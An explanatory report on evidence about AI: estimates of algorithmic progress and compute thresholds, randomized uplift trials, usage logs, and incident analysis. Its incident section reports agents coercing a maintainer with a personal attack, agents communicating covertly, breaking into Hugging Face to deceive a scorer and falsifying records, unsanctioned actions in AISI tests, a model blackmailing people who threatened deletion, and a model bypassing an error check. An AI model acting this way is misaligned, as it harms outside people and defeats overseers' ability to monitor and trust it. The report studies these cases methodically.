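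A more likely reason is the form of the equation. In their preferred version, Ho and colleagues assumed that switching to a transformer reduces the removable error by the same percentage at every size. If the transformer's advantage actually grew as developers spent more, much of that growth would appear in the equation as steady progress from new inventions over time. The team also tested versions in which the scaling exponents could change over time. These predicted the left-out models almost as well as the preferred version, so the released models gave little basis for choosing between the two accounts. Controlled experiments can distinguish them because researchers can train an old architecture with more compute than anyone used at the time, though so far they have done this only at small scale.

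### When developers choose compute to suit their algorithms

Another difficulty would remain even with perfect records. The simple equation assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, adds a term for the differences between them:

ln *L* = ln *B* − β ln *D* − γ(*Y* − *Y*₀) − βε

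Here ε measures how far a developer's algorithms are above or below the trend for that year. Outsiders cannot observe it, but the developer can estimate it from small experiments before deciding how much data and compute to use. In that case *D* and ε are correlated, and the regression attributes some of the effect of good algorithms to the amount of data, or the reverse.

The direction of the resulting error depends on which developers use more data. If those with the best algorithms also use the most data, the regression overestimates the effect of data, β, and therefore underestimates the rate of progress, γ/β. But a company with much better algorithms might already be ahead of its rivals and see no need for a huge dataset. Then developers with worse algorithms would use more data, and the regression would overestimate progress. Whitfill finds both scenarios plausible and writes that the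 sign of the error is hard to know.

He illustrates the size of the problem with a simulation that uses the dataset sizes and dates Ho and colleagues collected. He set the true rate of progress at 45 percent a year. The regression's estimate was 16.5 percent when ε and the logarithm of dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93 percent when the correlation was −0.5. These results depend on his assumption about how much developers' algorithms vary, and he cautions against taking the exact numbers too seriously.

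Whitfill does offer one piece of evidence about the direction. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If selection explains the whole difference, their estimated rate of progress is about nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and is not confident in any single cause, since the two values could differ for many reasons besides selection. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset.

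Later authors have not always kept these qualifications. Gundlach and colleagues cite the note as finding that progress may be an order of magnitude smaller, but do not mention that the bias could also make the estimates too low. Ho's account in the newsletter is closer to the original. He writes that the bias could make the estimates much too fast or much too slow, gives the ninefold figure as a possibility, and calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

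The ninefold correction also applies to the annual growth rate. Because growth compounds, dividing the rate by nine would reduce a total gain of 22,000 times to 22,000^(1/9), or about 3 times. That seems too low, because Gundlach and colleagues directly measured a gain of 7.9 times even in very small models. Selection may well have inflated the original estimate, but probably not by the full factor of nine.

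Whitfill suggests that researchers either look for something that changed developers' compute without affecting their algorithms, such as an unexpected chip shortage, or assign the compute or the algorithms themselves. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took the second approach. They collected a published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. No developer had chosen which dataset went with which recipe, so the selection that worried Whitfill could not occur.

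At the largest scale, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one improved results as much as using 12 times more compute, and switching recipes was equivalent to 3.7 times more. Much of what earlier studies called algorithmic progress may therefore have come from choosing and cleaning data better. Improving both together was equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.57 each year, or by about 15 over six years. That total is well below the 44 that the separate gains would suggest, and the annual rate is well below the roughly 3 times a year that Ho and colleagues had inferred from released models. The comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it excludes the switch to transformers that dominates Gundlach and colleagues' total. Patel and Han also warn that some innovations help only in larger models, where careful data selection may matter less. They scored their models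 on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, and quite different data might have worked best on a programming test.

### How quickly a compute threshold dates

Laws use training compute because developers can estimate it before training a model, whereas they can test for dangerous abilities only after training. The EU's AI Act set its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. A fixed threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to achieve the same performance with less compute, so the EU's Act allows the European Commission to amend its threshold.

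How soon an amendment is needed depends on the disputed rate. Suppose a capability takes 10²⁵ operations today and efficiency improves at a constant rate. The compute needed for the same capability would then fall as follows.

| Gain in efficiency per year | Operations needed after two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²³ |
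| 10 times | 10²³ | 10²¹ |

The first rate is Patel and Han's, from small models, and the second is Ho and colleagues', from released ones. The third is Ho's more recent best guess, which includes improvements in training after pretraining and has an 80 percent range of 2 to 50 times a year. At the slowest of the three rates, a regulator could leave the threshold unchanged for four years and miss only models within a factor of about six below it. At the fastest, a developer could reach the same capability after four years with a ten-thousandth of the compute.

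The historical total of 22,000 is a poor guide to which row is right. If Gundlach and colleagues are correct, most of it came from abandoning LSTMs, which leading developers had done years before the EU set its threshold. They also show how much the measured rate of progress depends on the comparison. In a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, efficiency improves by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, over which the advantage stays at a factor of 2. The relevant control condition for a threshold is the best training recipe available when the legislature chose the number, and no study of progress since 2012 directly estimates improvement over that recipe.

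Scale-dependent gains would also benefit large developers more than small ones. If a future architecture improved on transformers as transformers did on LSTMs, a developer with 10²² operations would get only about a fifteenth of the efficiency multiplier available to one with 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms might improve efficiency by a factor of only 20, less than hardware improved over the same period. A compute threshold would then become outdated more slowly for small developers than the headline rate implies. Models far above the threshold would become more capable per operation, but a single cut-off would not distinguish them from models just over it.

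Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) applies this reasoning to proposals for an outright cap on training compute. One proposal would set the limit at 10²⁴ operations and also restrict research on algorithms, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Forethought argues that the case for restricting research is weaker if most past gains depended on growing compute, since the cap itself would then hold back much of the progress. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, it compares a gain of 21,400 times between 2017 and 2025 at the moving frontier with 155 times for compute held at 10¹⁸ operations. The argument also counts against plans that let compute grow while trying to slow the discovery of better algorithms, because with enough compute even a badly built transformer would clearly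 outperform an LSTM, and researchers would be likely to notice.

However, small developers can also catch up through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. The usual accounting excludes the compute that went into the larger model, so a distilled model could fall far below a threshold while performing much like a model above it. Neither the ablation experiments nor the fitted curves for LSTMs and transformers include this effect.

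They also leave out reinforcement learning after pretraining, which Patel and Han credit with many of the gains of the last two years. Ho cites an estimate that training early reasoning models to work through a problem before answering improved their results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. Forethought suspects that such training works better in larger models but finds no conclusive evidence. Agreement among published rates offers little reassurance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that three well-known estimates imply that the required compute halves every 6 to 8 months, but two of them are for training a model and the third is for running one. A threshold on training compute could miss a capable model that used little compute in pretraining, and none of these figures indicates how often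 that will happen.

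## What do randomized trials with people add?

The evidence so far describes how well models working alone predict text, answer questions or withstand an attack, but many policies depend on what people can do with a model. A beginner may get little help from a model that can answer difficult biology questions, because he doesn't know what to ask. A programmer may spend more time checking a model's code than she saves by not writing it herself. Researchers can measure such effects by randomly assigning people to work with or without an AI system.

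### How an uplift study works

In these human uplift studies, researchers recruit participants, set a task and decide what the control group may use, which is often the internet without AI. Paskov and colleagues point out that the name can mislead, because access to AI sometimes makes people perform worse. Researchers can hide who had AI from the people who judge the results, but usually not from the participants, so part of the effect may come from what participants expect the system to do for them.

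The difference between the groups' average results estimates a causal effect on human performance, which tests of the model alone cannot measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes these trials from benchmarks, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. In an ordinary workplace, ability or ambition may influence who uses AI, but random assignment prevents this.

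Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts about 16 such studies, including some that will remain unpublished for commercial or security reasons. Six of the studies were about biology, and others covered software, cybersecurity and medicine. Half had 110 participants or fewer. Researchers have also used randomized designs to study AI persuasion and the wellbeing of chatbot users.

### What a perfect trial settles

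In *Will Your Policy Work?*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright explains that an ideal randomized trial can settle a causal question about the people who took part. If the group with AI does better on average, AI helped at least one participant. It may have harmed others, and the trial doesn't establish what AI would do for people who weren't in it.

Like Khosrowi, she uses class size as an example. A good trial in Tennessee showed that smaller classes improved children's results. California then reduced class sizes statewide within months in 1996, but results generally did not improve. Smaller classes require more teachers and rooms. Tennessee had enough of both, but California suddenly needed about 18,400 extra teachers, hired many who were poorly qualified, and took over rooms that schools had used for other kinds of learning.

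Cartwright calls good teachers and adequate rooms support factors, conditions that must be present for the policy to work. She compares them to the ingredients of a pancake, where leaving out the eggs ruins the whole thing. To predict what will happen in a new place, a policymaker needs to know the support factors and check whether that place has them. Cartwright argues that California needed such a causal model and that asking for more trials would have been a mistake. This seems too strong, since trials in several states might have revealed which conditions mattered, and she accepts that a negative result would have served as a warning. But repeating a trial in places that all had the conditions California lacked would not have helped.

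What the control group receives instead of the treatment also varies from place to place. Cartwright notes that social programmes that work in American trials often appear ineffective in Britain, where the services available to the control group tend to be better. Similarly, a new AI system may help people much more than a search engine does, but only slightly more than last year's free chatbot.

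### Two trials with programmers

Software development has the richest evidence, and it shows both why trials are valuable and how they can fail. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran its first trial with programmers between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster, as the blogger Dubach (2026) recounts, so a survey of them would have got even the direction of the effect wrong.

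This makes later surveys difficult to interpret. In one from May 2026, METR (2026) asked respondents how AI had changed the value of their work. They estimated an increase by a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. The first figure could be right even if tasks took longer, because value is not the same as speed. However, METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group, possibly because they had the earlier gap between belief and measurement in mind. METR also suspects that the highest estimates are exaggerated.

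METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, but some people presented the first figure as proof of an 18 percent productivity boost. Bowley (2026) corrects this misreading in *METR’s developer productivity research*. METR considers the results an unreliable guide to the current effect.

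The main reason is that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusal more common. Of the developers surveyed, 30 to 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided problems that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

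Random assignment could not correct for this, because it took place only after a developer had submitted a task. It made the submitted tasks comparable with one another, but had no influence on which tasks the developers submitted. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Imagine that all of a developer's tasks normally take equally long. AI reduces the time by 5 percent on 70 percent of them and by 50 percent on the other 30 percent, which the developer withholds. The trial would correctly report a saving of 5 percent for the tasks it included. The average saving on all the developer's work would be

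0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 50 = 18.5 percent

The real bias is probably smaller than in this example, since METR's figure of 30 to 50 percent is the share of developers who withheld at least some tasks, and they may have withheld a much smaller share of their tasks. METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup for these developers.

Other problems affected the comparison between work with and without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people give up on the hardest tasks when they can't use AI, the ones they complete will be unusually easy, which makes AI look less useful. Some developers also did something else while an AI agent, a program that works through a task by itself, was running, and then found it difficult to report how long the agent's task had taken.

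METR is considering several new designs, each with drawbacks. Researchers could give everyone the same tasks, but these would be less like the developers' own work. They could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the estimates would be noisier because developers differ so much. As AI tools become more useful, fewer people will agree to work without them for any pay that researchers can afford.

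An employer can avoid much of this problem by randomly choosing who gets a new tool first. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, which gave a random subset of their developers an early AI tool that suggests how to complete a line of code. Across 4,867 developers, those using the tool completed 26 percent more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 6 to 46 percent, which is wide despite the thousands of participants because their output varied so much. The result does not contradict METR's early slowdown, because the people, tools and measures were all different.

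### The same question in company records

Observational studies avoid the problem of recruiting people for a trial, because they use records of work that developers did anyway. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that developers should use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main version. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

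Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Much else changed at the company during that time, and the developers who adopted AI early had been far more productive than their colleagues even before they did. The researchers therefore compared each developer's output before and after adoption, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This method is called difference-in-differences. In simplified form, their equation is

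log(*y*ᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + β Adoptedᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

where *y*ᵢₜ is the number of pull requests by developer *i* in month *t*. The term αᵢ absorbs lasting differences between developers, and δₜ absorbs anything that affected the whole company in a given month. Adoptedᵢₜ is 1 in months when the developer used AI and 0 otherwise, and εᵢₜ is the remaining variation. Because the outcome is a logarithm, adoption multiplies output by e^β. If adopters went from 20 pull requests to 30 while their colleagues went from 20 to 24, for example, the estimated effect would be 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, or 25 percent more.

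The calculation is valid only if adopters would have followed the same trend as their colleagues had they not adopted AI. Output was flat before adoption, which supports this assumption. The assumption would still fail if developers tended to adopt AI in the same month they decided to work harder, and checking earlier months could not reveal this.

With this equation, adoption raised output by about 22 percent. The researchers prefer an estimate of 46 percent, which also includes a gain that grows as developers accumulate experience with AI. This gain accounts for most of the 46 percent, but the researchers treat it only as an association, because developers who produce more code also accumulate more AI-written code. Two other statistical methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave about 14 and 18 percent, and neither result was significant at the 5 percent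 level. The researchers argue that these methods wrongly attribute the company's steep rise in output in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI. They may be right, but the records aren't enough to tell, because AI use rose across the company while the models improved and the deadline approached.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The company's chosen measure did not capture these problems. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though this would not reveal every defect.

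In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a developer who was similarly active exactly one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many developers who appeared not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately.

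After adopting all three generations of tools, from code completion to agents that work alone, developers made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes). The gains were much smaller at later stages of production. Developers worked on 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases, the numbered versions of a program that other people can install. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in some of the four marketplaces they examined, but no increase in the use of new apps in any of them.

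They explain the pattern by bottlenecks. People still have to review and combine the code, so a large increase in one input produces a much smaller increase in finished software. In their model, if AI multiplies output at one stage by *A* while human effort at the next stage stays fixed, output at the next stage is multiplied by

[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

θ is how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier one, and ρ reflects how easily extra code can replace human effort. The data fit a ρ of about −3, which means extra code replaces effort poorly. If θ were 0.5, ten times as much code would raise output at the next stage by only 26 percent, and an unlimited amount would hardly raise it further. The researchers chose ρ to fit the observed decline, so the model shows that bottlenecks could produce the pattern but doesn't independently confirm that they did.

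Demirer and colleagues averaged each person's percentage change, so an average gain of 180 percent also doesn't mean that total output nearly tripled. If one developer goes from 2 commits to 4 and another from 50 to 55, the average gain is 55 percent, but total output rises by only 13 percent. The estimated gains were largest for the least active developers.

People may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would make any tool seem effective. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect. The other, Docker, was followed by a lasting 23 percent rise in commits, some of which may be a real benefit. Busy periods are therefore unlikely to explain a 180 percent increase, but a bias of about 20 points would account for much of the estimated 30 percent increase in releases. For code completion, the method gave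 a 36 percent gain, which is compatible with the 26 percent gain in the trials by Cui and colleagues. This makes the method more credible for code completion, but no similar trial yet supports the much larger estimates for agents.

The two sets of records also suggest different reasons why the gains grow. In the study by He and colleagues, output rose with a developer's accumulated use, but they could not separate this effect from the release of better models. Demirer and colleagues followed a group who had adopted Claude Code, an AI agent, within three weeks of its release. The group's gains rose sharply when a better model appeared, which suggests that the models improved more than the users did. A trial could distinguish these explanations by randomly assigning experienced and inexperienced users to older or newer models.

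These studies measured different quantities, so their results do not contradict each other. METR measured how long volunteers took on tasks they were willing to submit, He and colleagues counted proposed changes at one company that paid for unlimited AI use, and Demirer and colleagues followed public code from first draft to release. A regulator who wants to know whether AI makes programmers finish tasks faster should give most weight to trials, despite their selection problems. The figure for releases is more relevant to how much more software reaches the public.

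### A biology trial with no clear difference

A higher-stakes question is whether AI could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Models do well on written tests of biology, but laboratory work also takes manual skill and judgement. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little or no laboratory experience over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them had the internet, and half also had leading AI models with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Both groups attempted tasks that stood in for hazardous work.

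The preregistered main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it, but this is not evidence that AI had no effect. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

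The trial provided little information on this point because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Given the control group's actual rate of 6.6 percent, they calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12 percent.

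The researchers later fitted one statistical model to all five tasks, so that the results on each task helped inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86 percent. People with AI also tended to get through more of the steps in each task, even when they didn't finish. This evidence suggests a modest benefit, but it is weaker than a clear result on the main outcome would have been, because the researchers designed the analysis after seeing how rarely people succeeded.

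Among people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of those with AI succeeded on one task, compared with 63 percent of those without it, a statistically significant difference. With everyone included, the figures were 69 and 55 percent, and the difference narrowly missed significance. The second comparison is safer because it keeps the groups as originally assigned, whereas the people who stayed in each group may have differed in determination or skill. The trial also tested several tasks, and making more comparisons increases the likelihood that at least one will look significant by chance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5 percent instead of the usual 5 percent for new causal claims.

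Within the AI group, people who used the models more did not do better on that task. This doesn't show that AI was useless, because participants chose how much to use it. Those who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a real benefit. Comparisons like this are observational even within a randomized trial, and they are as open to confounding as any other observational comparison.

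The result's policy implications depend on who has the burden of proof. This trial is not enough for a regulator who must show that these models substantially help novices. Nor is it enough for a developer who must show that they don't, since the data leave room for a large effect. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their estimate as a worst case, because participants had only four hours of training in using AI and an attacker might spend months learning to use it well. Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for a real attacker, who would not start with a fully equipped laboratory.

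An earlier pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows how little a very small trial can establish. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) compared five employees who had an older AI model with five who had none. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI completed the experiment, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about one time in four. The researchers draw no conclusion about the size of the effect. They recommend that future studies concentrate on where people get stuck and how AI helps them, rather than on statistical significance. Such studies could identify Cartwright's support factors, but a regulator could not learn from them how often AI makes the difference between failure and success.

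### A treatment that keeps changing

Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, an AI model can change during the study, because the company can update it without telling anyone. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse far more requests after a study was designed but before it started, and that the researchers could no longer use the earlier version. If participants use different versions at the same time, the comparison between the groups may be unfair. If everyone with access switches together, the comparison remains valid, but it measures the effect of a changing series of models. Hong and colleagues added new models as companies released them. Their participants received GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, and the trial ended on 22 August, so the result mostly concerns the models available in June.

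Keeping AI away from the control group is also difficult, because anyone with a phone can open a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial can rarely get the drug elsewhere. Suppose that 20 percent of people succeed with AI and 10 percent without it, and that a fifth of the control group secretly uses AI with full benefit. The control group's success rate is then 12 percent, and the measured difference falls from 10 points to 8. In general, if a share *c* of the control group uses AI with full benefit, the trial measures only 1 − *c* of the true difference. In the biology trial, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to occasional use. Even if those four had benefited fully, the measured difference would have shrunk by only about 5 percent, though others may have used AI without admitting it.

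Researchers can block websites, supervise participants or promise not to dock their pay if they later admit breaking the rules. These measures work best in short, controlled studies, which resemble ordinary use the least. As AI becomes part of search engines and office software, a control group without any AI represents fewer and fewer people. It may then be more relevant to compare a new model with the AI that people already have.

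People also often read the results as forecasts. One of the experts observed that a trial shows how well people can use AI for a task now, while those responsible for safety usually want to know how well people could use it a few years after a model's release. A beginner who gets little help today might get much more after six months of practice with the same model. Researchers also have to restrict participants to one or a few ways of doing harm to keep a study manageable, and AI may still give an advantage in other ways of doing harm even if it gives none in those tested.

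Researchers can rerun a benchmark whenever a new model appears, but a new trial requires new participants and often months of work. To address unannounced updates, the experts proposed that developers keep a fixed version available for the length of a study. That would make the treatment well defined, but the developer might release a more capable model before the results were ready. Hong and colleagues published their findings in February 2026, six months after their last session.

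## What can incident reports, usage logs and employment data show?

Nobody can run a randomized trial on a whole labour market, or on the safety record of a product that millions of people already use. For such questions, governments depend on records kept for other purposes, such as a company's investigation of a security breach, a chatbot service's stored conversations, or a payroll firm's count of the people it pays. These records come from real conditions, which most experiments can only imitate. But nobody assigned the treatment, and the records often leave out cases in which nothing went wrong.

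### What an incident proves

An autonomous AI agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a programming library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him to reverse the decision. Anthropic (2026) cites the episode as a real-world warning sign in an overview of its own controlled tests of agents.

One such case refutes the claim that agents in ordinary use never try to coerce people. It also avoids an objection to many experiments on scheming, that the model misbehaved only because researchers had contrived the situation. But we can't tell from it how many other agents had their work rejected and did not try to coerce anyone.

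Collecting more incidents doesn't solve this problem. The number of reports in a year is the product of four quantities:

reports = uses × incidents per use × share noticed × share of those reported

A regulator usually sees only the left-hand side, while everything on the right may be changing. Here is an invented example, with the last two quantities combined:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
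| Agent sessions | 1 million | 5 million |
| Incidents per million sessions | 100 | 50 |
| Actual incidents | 100 | 250 |
| Share noticed and reported | 10 percent | 20 percent |
| Reports | 10 | 50 |

Reports rise fivefold, although total incidents rise only by a factor of 2.5 and the risk per session halves. The number of reports is therefore a poor guide both for someone deciding whether to use an agent, who needs the risk per session, and for an agency planning its emergency staff, which needs the total number of incidents.

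Even a leading company can notice only a very small share of its agents' misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May 2026 an internal team saw one of the company's agents using an improvised message board, and also saw some forbidden internet access. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what these observations meant, and the company did not connect its agents to a break-in at another firm until 20 July. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, so it will probably notice more misbehaviour even if its models behave no worse.

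### One event and 122 runs

The July break-in happened while OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the paper.

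Any rate calculated from these numbers depends on which agents are counted in the denominator. The 700 were more than half of the agents that used the message board, but at most a few percent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The investigators found most of their transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, so this collection can't show how the others behaved.

The 700 decisions were also not independent, because agents recruited one another, shared their discoveries and handed out assignments. If the message board had never appeared, perhaps none of them would have attacked Hugging Face. The episode is therefore closer to one observation than to 700 for estimating how often such an attack happens.

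In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. It counted 19 such actions. The tests involved seven models and took place between 25 and 28 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

The institute launched every run itself, so the denominator is known. The rate is 10 out of 122, or about 8 percent. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent interval would be roughly 4 to 15 percent. Some runs may not have been independent, since Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* mentions that agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse.

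The average also hides large differences between models. Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 therefore accounted for nine of the ten runs in which these actions occurred, and five of the seven models took no such actions. If the runs were divided equally, at about 17 per model, Mythos 5 misbehaved in roughly half of its runs.

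These figures apply only to the conditions of the test. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and the task called for hacking. An ordinary customer's agent works under different conditions, so the 8 percent figure doesn't estimate how often it would do the same. The figure also doesn't measure what the filters prevent, because that would require matching runs with the filters on.

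### Finding the cause of a single event

A regulator may still want to know why the break-in happened. With only one event, investigators have no averages to compare. Instead, they establish the order of events, look for evidence that would contradict each possible explanation and, if they can, repeat the situation with one condition changed.

Wijk and his co-authors spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board, matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. To check for gaps, they searched for the agents behind 100 randomly chosen messages, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity. They found that participation in the attack rose from about 20 percent of active agents to more than 90 percent after one agent announced a breakthrough. OpenAI also launched more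 agents around that time, but this alone would not explain why such a large share joined in.

The timing also helped to rule out the explanation that the agents broke in to steal the answers to their tasks, because they had worked out how to produce the answers days earlier. However, they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could deceive it.

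Another likely cause was that some tasks could not be solved. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. Yet OpenAI found that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident. A task from the unsolved group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one from the solved group:

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

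Chance can't plausibly explain a difference this large, but nobody assigned some agents to impossible tasks and others to possible ones in order to compare them. Agents with harder tasks may also have worked for longer, which gave them more time to find the board. And the tasks that no model has solved are not necessarily the impossible ones. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

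Repeating the situation gives stronger evidence. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. The comparison changed the instructions and software together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. It shows what might have prevented the break-in, but not why the model had this tendency. A single event can have several necessary causes. Solvable tasks, better isolation or closer monitoring might each have prevented the incident, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of it was due to each cause.

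The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* distinguishes misalignment, in which a model knows that it is violating the user's intent, from a mistake, in which it causes harm without realising. The same behaviour can fit either description. The essay lists ten alarming cases for which later work found more innocent explanations. In one, people threatened to delete Claude Opus 4.1, and it blackmailed them in 86 percent of runs. The rate fell to 18 percent when researchers removed one sentence from the prompt, which told the model to consider what the situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Most of the blackmail therefore depended on that sentence, though the remaining 18 percent still needs an explanation.

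Investigators can also vary the strength of a suspected cause. Another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was asked to correct a long list of errors in its code, but sometimes bypassed the check that reported them. If it was avoiding work, it should have done this less often when there were fewer errors to correct, and it did. The researchers also gave it opportunities to hide what it had done, and it did not take them. They treat this as weak evidence of innocence, because the model might have recognised the test.

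All of this depends on recreating the incident. Investigators need the full transcript and copies of the files, and any outside service the agent used may have changed since. Wijk and his co-authors could not question the main model in the break-in, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, though the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. There was so much text that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents involved.

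The origin of the behaviour is harder to establish. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during one of the training runs for the main model, and suspects that training agents to work in teams was responsible. Many other things change during training, so the rise alone is weak evidence for this explanation. A controlled experiment that trained similar models with and without teamwork would be a stronger test. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to examine whether specific training runs reinforced such behaviour. It accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

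### What usage logs count

Incident reports record only the cases that went wrong. A developer's usage logs also contain the ordinary cases, so they can supply the denominator for an incident rate. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues from OpenAI and several universities analysed a sample of about a million conversations from consumer accounts. To protect privacy, language models rather than people read and categorised the messages. The team compared the models' labels with human judgements on a small public set of conversations.

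Practical guidance, looking for information and writing together made up nearly 80 percent of use. Only 4.2 percent of messages were about computer programming, and 1.9 percent were about relationships and personal reflection. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent to more than 70 percent in about a year. A survey could not measure these shares as precisely, because people may not remember or admit what they asked.

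However, these are shares of one company's consumer traffic. The sample excluded business accounts, people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, and deleted conversations. Anthropic's *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) found that about 37 percent of conversations with Claude concerned computing and mathematical work. The two studies used different categories, and one counted messages while the other counted conversations, but the gap is too wide for these differences to explain fully. The services evidently attracted different customers. A regulator who relied on only one of these studies would badly misjudge how people use AI. Open-weight models may have no central log.

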